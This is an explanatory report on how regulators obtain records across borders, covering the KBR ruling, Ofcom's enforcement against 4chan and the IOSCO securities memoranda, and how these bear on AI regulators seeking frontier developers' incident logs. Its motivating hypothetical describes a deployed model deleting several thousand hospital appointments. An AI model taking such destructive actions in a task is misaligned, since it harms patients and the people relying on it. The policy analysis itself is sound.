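# Cross-border information sharing among AI regulators and the domestic powers it depends on

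## What a national regulator can demand, and where its power stops

In cross-border information sharing, a regulator obtains records from its counterpart in another country, usually because it cannot get them from the company that holds them. Securities regulators do this routinely. According to the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), they exchange bank and brokerage records under an agreement. AI regulators have similar difficulty getting records from frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies keep most of their records in their home countries but have customers nearly everywhere.

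Suppose a developer trains a model in its home country, and a government institute in a second country tests it before release. A hospital in a third country then uses the model to manage its appointments, and the model deletes several thousand of them. The AI regulator in the hospital's country wants the developer's internal logs to learn what the model did, whether the developer's staff had seen anything like it before, and how they responded. The logs are on servers in the developer's home country, where a foreign regulator's request may have no more legal force than a private citizen's.

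### How far a demand reaches

A regulator's demand to a foreign company can fail in two ways. The statute behind it may not cover foreign companies, in which case the regulator never had the power to make the demand. Or the statute may cover them, but the regulator cannot enforce the demand.

The UK Supreme Court decided *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), a fraud case, on the reach of the statute. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) was investigating the UK subsidiary of KBR, Inc, an American company, and in April 2017 it served the subsidiary with a notice demanding documents. The subsidiary handed over some material and said that any other material was with the parent in the United States. In July, officers of the parent flew to London for a meeting that the SFO had insisted they attend in person. When they said their board needed time to consider, SFO staff added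 the general counsel's name to a notice they had drafted that morning and handed it to her. The notice required the parent to produce documents held abroad, under threat of a criminal penalty.

A lower court upheld the notice, reasoning that the parent had a "sufficient connection" with Britain. All five Supreme Court justices disagreed. British courts presume that Parliament legislates only for British territory unless it indicates otherwise, partly because of international law and partly out of comity, the courtesy that states extend to one another's laws. The justices found no such indication in the fraud statute. Parliament had also later created a separate route for obtaining evidence abroad, the letter of request to a foreign authority, with safeguards that a unilateral demand would bypass. *SFO's International Investigatory Powers Curbed in Supreme Court Ruling* (2021), by the law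 firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the same court had said in an earlier case that a comparable order would be "a particularly startling breach of international law".

Both sides accepted that a British-registered company must produce documents it holds abroad, so a subsidiary cannot put its own records out of reach by storing them on a foreign server. But having a British subsidiary did not bring KBR's own records within reach. A frontier developer's local company may be little more than a sales office, and it could truthfully respond to a demand for logs by saying that they belong to the parent.

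A foreign company that trades in Britain directly is a harder case. The justices said they were not concerned with such companies, and Qureshi, O'Shea and colleagues (2021), in *Case Comment*, list them among those the judgment does not cover. But the question may be less open than this suggests, because the court also pointed out that the Companies Act 1985 expressly covered foreign companies doing business in Britain, whereas the fraud statute had no such words. The court thought this inconsistent with reading the fraud statute to cover them. A legislature can easily fix the omission by adding those words.

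Under the Online Safety Act 2023, companies that provide an online service to people in Britain must comply with the Act wherever they are based, as the communications regulator explains in Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine*. Enforcing the Act against companies abroad is difficult. The message board 4chan is a Delaware company with about 1.4 million British visitors a month, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void* (2026). In spring 2025 it ignored Ofcom's binding requests for information. Ofcom fined it £20,000 that October and another £520,000 in 2026 for other alleged breaches, according to Curcio's *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (2026). 4chan sued Ofcom in Washington, but a federal judge dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom, as an arm of a foreign state, has sovereign immunity.

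Ofcom's victory was narrow. The judge added that Ofcom would most likely have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where the companies had their only operations, and that they could then turn to American courts (The Straits Times, *US court dismisses 4chan's case against Britain's media regulator*). 4chan's lawyer, Byrne (2026), predicts "a very chilly reception" for Ofcom there in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. He is partisan, and the remark he relies on was not the basis for the decision, so the question remains open. Still, Ofcom's chief executive told a parliamentary committee in October that if foreign courts obstructed it, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money.

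4chan also argued that Ofcom's orders had no effect in the United States because Ofcom had emailed them instead of using the legal assistance treaty between the UK and the US. Some laws require a foreign company to appoint a legal representative, a person or firm inside the country who accepts official papers on its behalf. Having a representative would weaken an argument like 4chan's and help prove that the company received the demand. But it doesn't by itself give the regulator anything to seize if the company does nothing.

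A regulator can enforce its demands on a foreign company through the company's local assets and, less directly, through control of the market. If the company has property in Britain, Ofcom can obtain a court judgment and send in bailiffs. Ofcom can also ask a court to order internet providers to block any company's site, but only for a continuing breach of the Act, not for an unpaid fine alone. Ofcom had issued eleven fines and companies had paid two, according to LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*. Of the nine services with unpaid fines, four had blocked British users, two had introduced age checks, and three remained available with the risks unaddressed. This outcome is tolerable for a regulator that wants to protect children, as Ofcom's chief executive suggested, but poor for one that wants information, because a company that leaves the market hands over nothing.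 If a frontier developer withdrew its model from a country, somebody elsewhere could still use the model to attack that country's computers.

Companies that intend to stay in a country behave differently. In February 2026 Ofcom sent information notices to Meta, TikTok and X, asking for detailed figures on content moderation. The companies challenged the notices in the High Court in London and lost on 30 October. They objected mainly to the burden, which X put at millions of pounds, according to The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog over online safety*. In the arguments reported, they did not claim to be beyond Ofcom's power. A frontier developer with offices and paying customers in a country looks more like Meta than like 4chan, although the regulator presumably has less leverage where the market is small.

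### The capacities that sharing requires

Instead of pursuing the developer, the regulator in the hospital's country can write to its counterpart in the developer's home country. The regulator that asks is the requesting authority, and the counterpart is the requested authority. Whether the logs arrive then depends largely on the requested authority's own law, which has to supply three legal capacities:

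- Compulsory power is the power to require documents, answers or access, with a penalty for refusal.
- Assistance power is the authority to use compulsory power on behalf of a foreign regulator, even where nobody may have broken a domestic law.
- An information gateway is a legal provision that permits a regulator to give confidential information to another authority.

If the requested authority lacks compulsory power, it can only ask the developer for the logs, and it has nothing to send if the developer declines. An authority with compulsory power but no assistance power could demand the logs for its own inquiry. But it has to refuse this request, because the deleted appointments were in a foreign hospital and no domestic offence is apparent. An authority with both powers but no gateway may obtain the logs and then break the law by passing them on. Securities regulators have faced this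 last obstacle. According to IOSCO, by the time their agreement had 24 signatories, several of them had needed to ask their governments to change the law on sharing information with foreign counterparts.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission has all three capacities, according to a training outline by its staff, SEC (2004). Congress allows it to investigate on behalf of a foreign securities regulator even if the conduct would not violate American law. Before it agrees, it must consider whether the foreign regulator has promised to help in return and whether helping would prejudice the American public interest. It can use the same powers as in domestic cases, including powers over banks, telephone companies, internet providers and individuals it does not regulate. Because American freedom-of-information law might have exposed foreign records to public request, the SEC obtained an exemption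 for records whose disclosure would violate the foreign regulator's own law. In the 2004 fiscal year, it answered about 340 foreign requests and made about 330 of its own.

Not every request requires all three capacities. A gateway is enough when the requested authority already has the information in its files. In the hospital case, the institute that tested the model could release its own test report under a gateway alone. The developer holds the logs, so an authority needs the other two capacities as well to obtain them before sharing them. A country that requires developers to file regular reports therefore makes sharing easier even if it never enacts an assistance power, because more of the information is already on file when a request arrives.

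A regulator's power to demand information can also depend on the purpose of the request. The SFO's notice to KBR was part of an investigation into a suspected offence, while Ofcom's notices to Meta, TikTok and X were part of continuing supervision. LBC's *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom* reports that Ofcom wanted the figures to review its codes of practice and judge the scale of the risk to users. According to Sada El-Balad's *ضربة قانونية لـ ميتا وتيك توك وإكس*, the High Court held that Ofcom can use its statutory power without having a specific regulatory task behind each request. A power to assist foreign regulators may be narrower. If it covers only suspected violations, a regulator cannot use it to help a foreign counterpart that wants to read a developer's test results every few months, before anything has gone wrong. Securities regulators have a separate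 agreement for supervisory requests.

### Memoranda, treaties and safety institutes

A treaty binds states under international law, and governments often need their legislatures to approve it or change domestic law to carry it out. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement by agencies of how they intend to treat one another's requests. It ordinarily creates no legal duty, and it cannot give an agency a power that its legislature has withheld. IOSCO's *Text of the EMMoU*, the enhanced version of the securities regulators' agreement, allows a regulator to refuse a request that would require it to break the law. The SEC outline treats the regulators' legal authority as the most important condition of cooperation. It also mentions that the SEC had worked with Austria, Guernsey and the Isle of Man through informal contacts.

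The existing treaties on mutual legal assistance serve criminal justice, which limits their use to regulators. Qureshi and colleagues welcome the KBR ruling but acknowledge that critics find the treaty procedures "ponderous". As the UK Supreme Court describes it, the 1990 British statute on requests for assistance let a judge issue one only if someone had committed an offence or there were reasonable grounds to suspect it, so a supervisor who suspected no offence could not have used it.

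An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced models. Unlike a regulator, which can require information and punish a refusal, it usually has no power to compel developers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) separates the two roles. Institutes would test models, and regulators might eventually use the results to decide whether a developer may release a model. If the institute in the hospital case tested the model by consent, it has only what the developer chose to show it and what its own tests found. It cannot require the developer to hand over the logs, even though it may well understand the model better than any regulator does.

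### The information at issue

Evaluation results record tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon or evading human control. Belfield lists safety-test results among the things that governments may require from developers, along with notice of large training runs, reports on large data centres, and security measures that protect models from theft. Incident logs record what a model did when something went wrong and how staff responded. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, sometimes long before release, which outsiders can rarely observe. The general case for giving regulators this information is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), so a regulator that waits for public evidence may learn of them late.

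Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Belfield thinks that independent testing may require access to them. But sending them to a foreign authority creates another copy that could be stolen, and a detailed account of the company's security would help a thief. The regulator in the hospital's country would seldom need the weights or the security details. It could answer most of its questions from the logs, perhaps with some supervised access to the model on the developer's own machines.

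## How a request works under the securities regulators' agreement

### From bilateral memoranda to a single text

Before 2002, some securities regulators exchanged investigative records under bilateral memoranda. In a press release for the twentieth anniversary of the 2002 agreement, IOSCO (2022) called the resulting network complicated and cumbersome. The agreement had 131 signatories in early 2026, which would need 8,515 bilateral memoranda to cover every pair.

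In May 2002 IOSCO's members adopted a single text for all of them, the *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (MMoU). Its preamble refers to the growth of cross-border trading and to the attacks of 11 September 2001. IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for regulators that want to join, describes the provisions as a compilation of resolutions and agreements that members had already adopted.

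IOSCO revised the text in May 2012, and signatories still use that version. Any amendment needs a unanimous recommendation from the signatories. This may be one reason IOSCO later put additional powers into a separate agreement, the Enhanced MMoU (EMMoU), instead of rewriting the original.

The older memoranda remain valid. *Investigatory assistance and exchange of information*, from Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission, lists memoranda with Australia from 1993 and 2001 alongside the two multilateral ones. In some places, a regulator could not adopt the new memorandum on its own. The chairman of Ontario's regulator signed it in October 2002, but it could take effect only with the approval of the province's finance minister, according to the Ontario Securities Commission's *IOSCO Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002).

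### Writing the request

In a hypothetical case, a drug company receives a takeover bid on a Thursday and its share price rises by a third. Two days earlier, somebody had bought 300,000 of its shares through a broker in another country. The stock exchange's records identify the broker but not the broker's client. The regulator in the drug company's country suspects insider dealing, which is trading on important information that the public does not have. It cannot force the foreign broker to name the client, but its counterpart in the broker's country can. Both regulators have signed the MMoU.

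Under paragraph 8, the requesting authority writes to its counterpart's designated contact office. It has to describe:

- the facts behind the investigation and the purpose of the request
- the help it wants, and why that help would be useful
- anything it knows that could help to locate the records, such as the broker's name and the time of the trade
- any special precautions, such as keeping the inquiry from the client
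- the laws that may have been violated.

On a form attached to the MMoU, the requesting authority gives a chronology, the period for which it wants documents, and the dates of any earlier requests in the matter. It also explains how the conduct may have broken the law, and it can ask to take part in interviews. In an emergency, it can make the request by telephone or fax, provided it confirms the request in a signed original.

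This threshold is modest because the MMoU requires the requesting authority to have a suspicion and an explanation, but not proof or a court order. If the authority asked for all of the broker's trades in foreign shares over the past year without suspecting any particular conduct, it would struggle to name a law that may have been violated. The requested authority could then refuse the request for not complying with paragraph 8.

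### Obtaining the records

Paragraph 7(b) lists the help signatories can expect from one another. It covers relevant material in the requested authority's own files, as well as records held by a broker or bank. Those records must be detailed enough to reconstruct the trade, including the movement of money into and out of the accounts. They must also identify the account holder, the person who really owns or controls the account, the amount, price and time of the trade, and the individual and firm that handled the order.

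In the invented case, the broker's file names a small local company as the account holder. The requested authority can find out who owns or controls a company organised in its own jurisdiction, and it learns that the owner is the brother-in-law of a lawyer who worked on the bid. The bank's records show that the lawyer supplied the money on the Monday. If the company had been organised in a third country and the broker had not recorded its owner, the requesting authority would probably have needed to send another request to that country.

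The list is a minimum, since the assistance available is "without limitation", but a regulator has less to rely on when it asks for something outside the list. Telephone records might show that the lawyer called his brother-in-law on the Monday, but paragraph 7(b) does not mention them. The EMMoU covers them, along with internet providers' records and audit papers, as Malaysia's securities regulator explained in a statement on the financial news service Mondo Visione.

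Under paragraph 9, the requested authority hands over what is in its files and orders the broker, the bank or anyone else who may have the documents to produce them. The wording is firmer for documents than for witnesses, because the authority "will require" documents but only "will seek" answers to questions. According to IOSCO's guide, a signatory must at least be able to take statements from people who agree to give them, so in some countries the employee who took the order could decline to talk.

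Unless the two authorities agree otherwise, the requested authority follows its own country's procedures and chooses the people who carry them out. The broker receives an order from its own regulator under its own country's law, rather than a demand from foreign investigators. This avoids the territorial problem in the KBR case. Where local law permits, someone from the requesting authority may sit in on an interview and supply specific questions.

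The brother-in-law cannot use the MMoU to block the request, because paragraph 6(d) gives private persons no right to challenge one. The paragraph does not remove any right he has under domestic law, so if people in his country can contest a regulator's order in court, he can presumably contest this one.

The requested authority does not need to hold every power itself. Some securities regulators cannot obtain bank records directly and must go through another public body. IOSCO accepts this if the other body can also act on a foreign regulator's behalf and applies compatible rules on refusal, use and confidentiality. IOSCO usually expects that body to make a written commitment. The broker must also have kept the records. IOSCO treats five years as the normal retention period, so investigators who start later may find nothing to collect, whatever powers the regulators have.

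The MMoU does not set a deadline for replies. The requesting authority can only state on the form when it would like a reply. The MMoU also does not settle who pays, although the two authorities are supposed to consult if a request looks likely to involve substantial cost.

### Using the records and keeping them confidential

Once the records arrive, paragraph 10 allows the requesting authority to use them for the purpose it gave in the request and for purposes within the same general framework. It can bring civil or administrative proceedings against the lawyer and his brother-in-law, or help prosecutors with a criminal case. These proceedings may be public, so the bank statements could be disclosed in open court.

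The requesting authority needs the requested authority's consent to use the information for any other purpose. If the statements suggest that the lawyer also evaded tax, the requesting authority cannot pass them to the tax office without that consent. A careful requesting authority will therefore think about later uses when it writes the request, and the form has a place for uses beyond the standard ones.

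Paragraph 10 also lets the requesting authority share information with self-regulatory organisations, such as an exchange that polices its own members. An exchange may have commercial interests. The authority must first make sure the exchange can keep the information confidential and will not use it for competitive advantage.

Under paragraph 11, both authorities keep the request and its contents confidential. If the requested authority cannot obtain records without explaining whom they are for, it may reveal that a foreign regulator has asked for them, but only after consulting that regulator.

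A court may also demand the records. Suppose a shareholder who sold on the Tuesday sues the lawyer and obtains an order for the requesting authority's file. The requesting authority must notify the authority that supplied the records and raise any available legal exemptions or privileges before it complies. If those fail, it hands the records over, because the MMoU does not override domestic law. The records are therefore protected only as far as the requesting authority's own disclosure law allows, which is why the SEC has its freedom-of-information exemption.

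Regulators can also share information without being asked. While studying the broker's records, the requested authority might notice that the same company bought shares in a third country just before another takeover. Under paragraph 13, the authority should make all reasonable efforts to tell that country's regulator. IOSCO's 2024 annual report mentions new guidance on good practice in unsolicited assistance.

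The text is less clear about what the third regulator may do with the tip. Paragraph 11 protects it as confidential, but paragraph 10 defines permissible use by the purposes stated in a request, and there was no request here. A cautious regulator would ask for consent before using the tip in court, or send its own request for the underlying records.

### Why a signatory should help

Under paragraph 6(a), the MMoU creates no legally binding obligations and does not supersede domestic law. If the requested authority ignores the insider-dealing request, the requesting authority cannot sue it for breaking the agreement, but can complain to the other signatories, who together form a monitoring group. That group can recommend giving a signatory time to comply, conducting a full peer review or publishing notice of its non-compliance. It can also recommend suspension or expulsion, which a smaller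 committee decides on. In October 2024, IOSCO introduced a handbook with timeframes for handling such complaints and created a new group to make the initial decisions, according to its annual report.

Because the agreement is non-binding, signatories have no legal obligation to comply with it, but they also don't have to agree on a common securities law. Each one carries out requests within its own legal framework. A signatory can leave on thirty days' notice, although it should continue to help with requests made before it gave notice. Information it has already received stays confidential.

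Paragraph 6(b) partly offsets this looseness. In it, the signatories represent that no domestic secrecy or blocking law should prevent them from collecting the information listed in paragraph 7(b) or providing it to a requesting authority. Bank secrecy is the typical example. IOSCO checks this representation about an applicant's domestic law before admitting it. The representation gives a requesting authority some assurance, before it makes a request, that it can legally obtain the records it wants.

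The representation also narrows the grounds of refusal. Under paragraph 6(e), a requested authority may refuse in four situations:

- Helping would require it to violate domestic law.
- Its own country has already begun criminal proceedings against the same persons on the same facts, or has finally punished them on the same charges.
- The request does not comply with the MMoU.
- Refusal is justified by the public interest or an essential national interest.

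Paragraph 6(b) is meant to stop signatories from using the exception for domestic law to withhold the listed records. Without it, the exception could defeat the whole agreement, because a government could pass a secrecy law and its regulator could then cite that law to refuse requests. A signatory that refuses to provide bank statements because of bank secrecy contradicts what it represented when it signed. But the representation cannot repeal a law, and the law may change after a regulator has signed. If domestic law does block a request, the other signatories can only consult the regulator, put pressure on it or expel it.

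Bank and brokerage records are full of personal data, and privacy law restricts how European financial regulators can send it outside the European Economic Area. In 2019, regulators inside and outside the area set up a further administrative arrangement with data-protection safeguards. According to IOSCO's annual report, 63 members had signed it by the end of 2024, fewer than half the number that had signed the MMoU. Some of the others may have little need to exchange personal data with Europe.

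Even if the broker's country has already convicted the lawyer, the exception for earlier proceedings does not apply if the requesting authority shows that the penalty it seeks would be of a different kind or would not duplicate the first. The authority can then still obtain the records. It might argue, for instance, that it wants to ban him from its own market.

The national-interest exception is the most open to interpretation, because the MMoU does not define it and the requested authority decides for itself whether it applies. As with any refusal, that authority must give its reasons and consult the requesting authority. A claim of national interest would look strange in an ordinary insider-dealing case, and the other signatories would probably notice. It would be easier to justify if the records concerned a state-owned company or a sensitive technology.

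Commercial confidentiality is not one of the listed grounds for refusing a request, so a broker cannot stop one merely by showing that the documents are valuable to its business. A regulator might still treat serious commercial harm as a matter of public interest. The lack of a confidentiality exception seldom matters much for a broker's account statements, but it could matter for a frontier developer's test results.

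Paragraph 7(c) requires signatories to have the power to assist each other. Suppose the law in the broker's country forbids insider dealing only by a company's own directors and employees. The lawyer was neither, so he broke no insider-dealing law there. Many arrangements for criminal matters require the conduct to be an offence in both countries, which would end the request. Paragraph 7(c) does not allow a signatory to refuse for that reason.

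Paragraph 7(c) applies only to the subjects the MMoU covers: fraud and manipulation in securities and derivatives, the issue and sale of securities, the firms that trade them or manage funds, and the markets where trading takes place. A regulator could not use the MMoU to obtain bank records for an investigation that concerned only tax. Because these subjects are fairly narrow and most countries regulate them in some form, governments may have found it easier to let their regulators help investigate conduct that was lawful at home.

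### How much regulators use it

The MMoU had eight signatories in its first year. IOSCO counted 129 in October 2022 and 130 at the end of 2024, and its *2026 Work Program* (2026) gives 131. Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) reports that members welcomed Belize as the latest signatory in May 2026, but gives no new total.

Use of the agreement has grown much faster than its membership. The figures up to 2008 come from a background note carried by Mondo Visione, and the 2021 figure comes from IOSCO's anniversary release. The 2024 figure comes from IOSCO's annual report, which counts the MMoU and the EMMoU together.

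| Year | Reported requests or exchanges |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 56 |
| 2004 | 307 |
| 2005 | 384 |
| 2006 | 526 |
| 2007 | 726 |
| 2008 | 867 |
| 2021 | 5,532 |
| 2024 | 6,359 |

Requests rose from 56 to 5,532 over eighteen years, an almost hundredfold increase. The anniversary release mistakenly gives the period as eight years. IOSCO puts the total over the life of the MMoU at 63,000.

New members must account for part of the early growth in requests, since each one could both send and receive them. Between 2021 and 2024, the annual number of requests rose by 15 per cent while the number of signatories hardly changed, so most of that increase came from existing members using the agreement more.

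In the early years, regulators still sent many of their requests through other channels. The signatories together made only 307 requests under the MMoU in 2004, fewer than the SEC alone answered through all channels in its 2004 fiscal year. Some of the later growth in MMoU requests may therefore consist of requests that regulators would once have made informally or under a bilateral memorandum.

It is also unclear whether the figures count requests or exchanges. The background note calls them requests, but IOSCO's release uses both words for the same number. If they count requests, they include any that the requested authority refused or never answered. The totals also don't show how long replies took or whether they were useful. IOSCO evidently thinks practice could be more consistent, because its plans for 2026 include training on compliance as well as reviews of how the MMoU is interpreted.

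### Supervision, which the agreement leaves out

A securities regulator also has to watch firms before anything goes wrong. If a foreign broker handles a large share of the trading in its market, the regulator will want to know whether the broker is solvent and well run. The MMoU is poorly suited to this, because the regulator has to identify in each request a law that may have been violated.

Regulators therefore make separate agreements for supervision, often still between just two regulators. The SEC and its French counterpart, the AMF, announced one on 20 October 2026. It covers certain investment advisers and funds that operate in both countries, and the SEC will consider it when processing French asset managers' applications to register in the United States, according to Newsfile's *SEC and AMF Announce Supervisory MOU To Enhance Cooperation* (2026). French firms can therefore benefit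 from the AMF's willingness to share information.

Regulators in the Asia-Pacific region have a multilateral version, which Malaysia's regulator signed in October 2022. Under the Asia-Pacific Regional Committee's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding for Supervisory Cooperation*, a regulator can ask for information when a foreign firm applies for a licence, and later during its continuing oversight of the firm. The regulator has to explain its supervisory purpose but need not suspect a violation. It may receive financial statements, regulatory reports or early warning notices from its counterpart's files, or ask the counterpart to obtain further documents.

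The memorandum also covers visits to a firm's premises. The visiting regulator normally gives thirty days' notice, and the two regulators decide whether to visit together or have one go alone. Local law may require the local regulator's consent. After the visit, the visiting regulator shares a summary of what it found, as far as is reasonable. In an emergency that threatens a market or a firm, the regulators undertake to use their best efforts to keep each other informed.

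These commitments are weaker than those in the MMoU. Cooperation depends on each regulator's resources as well as its legal powers, and the main text has no equivalent of the MMoU's representation about secrecy laws in paragraph 6(b). A regulator "may" pass on useful information without a request, whereas under the MMoU it should make all reasonable efforts to do so. The grounds for refusal are similar and include public interest and national security.

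The Asia-Pacific memorandum also allows a regulator to use the information it receives only for supervision. If a routine report on the broker reveals the suspicious purchase of drug-company shares, the requesting authority must make an additional request before it can use the report to bring a case. It makes that request under the procedures of the MMoU or the EMMoU, or others that its counterpart indicates. This takes time, but it prevents a regulator from using a supervisory request to avoid the conditions attached to an enforcement request. It may also make regulators more willing to share routine reports, since they keep some control over how the reports are used.

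The memorandum covers regulated firms that outsource work to a company in another signatory's territory. The firm's regulator can ask the local regulator for information from that company or for a visit to its premises. The local regulator may have no legal power over the company, in which case it only has to explain why it cannot help.

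## Admission by legal power: how securities regulators screen signatories

Before a regulator can join the MMoU, officials from existing signatories examine its country's laws to see whether the regulator could answer the requests it would receive. The review can take several months, according to IOSCO's guide for applicants.

### The questionnaire and the examiners

The head of the regulator sends IOSCO's secretariat answers to nine questions, with copies of the statutes and rules that support each answer.

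| Question | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|
| 1. Obtaining information | It can get the records needed to reconstruct a trade and find out who was behind it |
| 2. Taking statements | It can question people who may know something, at least if they agree |
| 3. Sharing | It can send foreign signatories what it has on file and obtain new material for them |
| 4. Subjects | It can help with every subject the MMoU covers, even if another domestic body regulates some of them |
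| 5. Independent interest | It can help even where nobody could have broken a domestic law |
| 6. Record-keeping | Firms have to keep the relevant records and face penalties if they do not |
| 7. Secrecy | No secrecy or blocking law stops it from obtaining or sending the information |
| 8. Use | Foreign authorities can use what it sends in their proceedings, including criminal ones |
| 9. Confidentiality | Its staff must protect foreign requests and records, and face penalties for leaks |

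Question 1 covers compulsory power, question 5 covers assistance power, and questions 3 and 7 cover the information gateway. For question 1, the applicant must explain what it can do if somebody refuses to hand over records, including any penalties. It must also explain whether it can compel people it does not supervise, such as a broker who should have registered but never did. A body that relied on voluntary cooperation could not answer satisfactorily unless another public body could use compulsion on its behalf.

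The secretariat checks that the applicant has answered every question, cited specific legal provisions and enclosed their text. It then passes the application to one of seven verification teams, whose members have experience of enforcement and cross-border requests. The team questions the applicant by telephone or email, sometimes more than once, and writes a report on whether the applicant's law satisfies the MMoU. The applicant can comment on a draft of the report.

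The report goes to the Screening Group, which consists of signatories' representatives and meets three times a year. If the group intends to recommend rejection, it tells the applicant which provisions it cannot meet and gives it a hearing. The chairs of IOSCO's Board, its Growth and Emerging Markets Committee and the signatories' monitoring group make the final decision, which the applicant can ask the Board to review. Officials with a conflict of interest recuse themselves at every stage.

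IOSCO warns applicants that none of these officials is an expert in the applicant's legislation. The officials therefore depend heavily on the applicant's account of its law, although they can ask for the text and press for explanations. Other members can also read the applicant's answers on a restricted part of IOSCO's website.

The procedure is better at testing whether a regulator can help than whether it will do so quickly or willingly. A signatory's law can also obstruct disclosure after admission, as American regulators found when they sought audit papers from China.

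### Assistance powers in American and British law

A regulator whose investigative powers cover only breaches of domestic law needs specific legislation to pass question 5.

The Insider Trading and Securities Fraud Enforcement Act of 1988 allowed the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate on behalf of foreign securities authorities, by adding section 21(a)(2) to the Securities Exchange Act. The foreign authority must state that it is conducting an investigation it considers necessary to determine whether someone has violated, is violating or is about to violate the securities laws it enforces. The SEC may then conduct whatever investigation it thinks necessary to collect the evidence, even if the suspected conduct would not violate American law.

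Section 21(b) lets the SEC subpoena witnesses and records for its investigations, a power that Section 21(a)(2) does not itself grant. Because Congress made a foreign request a sufficient reason to open an investigation, the SEC can use its ordinary subpoenas to answer that request. If a bank ignores the subpoena, the SEC can ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt.

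In Britain, section 169 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the financial regulators act at the request of an overseas regulator. They can require information from firms they authorise, or appoint an investigator with powers borrowed from domestic cases. If someone refuses to cooperate without a reasonable excuse, a court can treat the refusal as contempt. In deciding whether to help, the British regulator may consider:

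- whether the other country would give Britain similar help
- whether the case concerns a law with no close parallel in Britain, or a claim of jurisdiction that Britain does not recognise
- how serious the case is, and how important it is to people in Britain
- whether helping would otherwise be in the public interest.

The regulator can also make its help conditional on a contribution to the cost. It can let a foreign official take part in an interview, but only if the information will have safeguards equivalent to those in British law.

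The regulator may weigh the lack of a parallel British law, but it can still assist without one. This discretion lets the regulator comply with paragraph 7(c) of the MMoU, under which a signatory should not refuse merely because the conduct would have been lawful at home. If Parliament had made a parallel offence a strict condition for assistance, a British regulator would have had difficulty with question 5.

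Section 169 does not authorise the regulator to send the results abroad. Another part of the Act, beginning at section 348, prohibits disclosing confidential information without consent. The Treasury can create exceptions by regulation, and these are the gateway for sending the results abroad.

Both laws cover only financial matters. The American law applies to requests from foreign securities authorities, and the British law to requests from regulators whose functions resemble those of Britain's own financial authorities. An AI regulator seeking a developer's logs could use neither, so its own legislature and those of its counterparts would need to enact similar laws.

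### Members that promise to change their law

A regulator that lacks one of the required powers can still apply. If the examiners find a gap in its law, IOSCO can invite it to join a separate list, Appendix B, once it has promised in writing to seek the missing authority. The regulator can keep its place on the list confidential. IOSCO tells it which provisions of the MMoU it fails to meet but leaves the country to decide how to change its law. Once the law has changed, the regulator reapplies and goes through the same screening. Until then it cannot send or receive requests under the MMoU.

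South Korea and Uruguay moved from this list to full status in June 2010. Korea's regulator signed that month, according to FSB (2013), a survey by the Financial Stability Board. IOSCO's announcement, which appears in A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO’s Fight Against Cross Border Securities Market*, says that earlier assessments had found gaps in both regulators' powers and new ones found the gaps closed. It does not name the laws that either country had changed.

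For Uruguay, the most likely candidate is the securities market law it had enacted six months earlier, *Ley 18627* (2009). Under articles 54, 55 and 111, brokers and the firms that keep securities registers owe their clients professional secrecy, but cannot invoke it against the Central Bank, which regulates the market. A broker therefore has no right to withhold a client's name from the bank, and article 119 allows the bank to suspend or close a firm that obstructs its inspections.

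The connection between this law and Uruguay's admission is an inference from the timing and the subject. None of these four articles mentions foreign regulators, so the bank's authority to assist them presumably comes from elsewhere in Uruguayan law. The articles do show how a country can keep information secret from the public while letting the regulator obtain it. This is a much smaller reform than abolishing secrecy altogether, and probably easier to pass.

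### From deadlines to penalties

In 2005 IOSCO's members agreed that by 1 January 2010 every member responsible for securities regulation must sign the MMoU or formally commit to seeking the powers needed to sign it. Regulators that wanted to join IOSCO would have to sign as a condition of membership.

IOSCO announced in January 2010 that it had reached this goal, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Completes Global Framework To Fight Against Cross-Border Market Abuse* (2010). Mondo Visione also reports that in June IOSCO said 96 per cent of its 115 members had either qualified or committed to doing so. A-Team Insight reports that 67 regulators had been accepted as signatories and 43 had committed to removing the obstacles, so only about 58 per cent of members had shown that they could answer a request.

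The committed group included the regulators of some sizeable markets. An undated copy of the list from IOSCO includes those of Russia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates.

In its 2010 resolution, IOSCO set these members a new deadline of 1 January 2013 to apply for full status. It would publish a watch list of those that missed it and a list of members that had never applied. It also promised more technical help for regulators that needed to change their law.

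By the next resolution, in May 2012, 82 members had signed and 40 had not. IOSCO raised the possibility of limiting non-signatories' influence over its important decisions, but also promised them a comprehensive programme of technical assistance and political support. Zagaris (2012), in *IOSCO Marks 10th Anniversary of Multilateral MOU by Carrot and Stick Approach*, described the combination as carrot and stick.

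The January 2013 deadline passed with many members still outside, and IOSCO published their names on 28 February. Later that year, when 97 members had signed and 28 had not, it adopted Resolution 6/2013. According to the text from IOSCO (2013), the remaining non-signatories would lose their standing in stages:

- From 30 September 2013, they could not nominate candidates for leadership positions.
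- From 31 March 2014, IOSCO would ask those already in such positions to step down.
- From 30 June 2014, they could not take part in IOSCO's policy committees.
- From 30 September 2014, they could not vote.

A regulator could recover its committee seats and its vote by signing. But its legislature controlled the powers that the regulator lacked and needed in order to sign, and few legislators probably cared much about a seat on an IOSCO committee.

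Another measure in the resolution could have mattered more to them. From 30 September 2013, IOSCO's members were to consider taking precautions when authorising or supervising firms linked to non-signatory countries, because those countries could offer only limited help with enforcement. A broker from such a country might then find it harder to get a licence abroad, and would have a commercial reason to ask its own government for reform.

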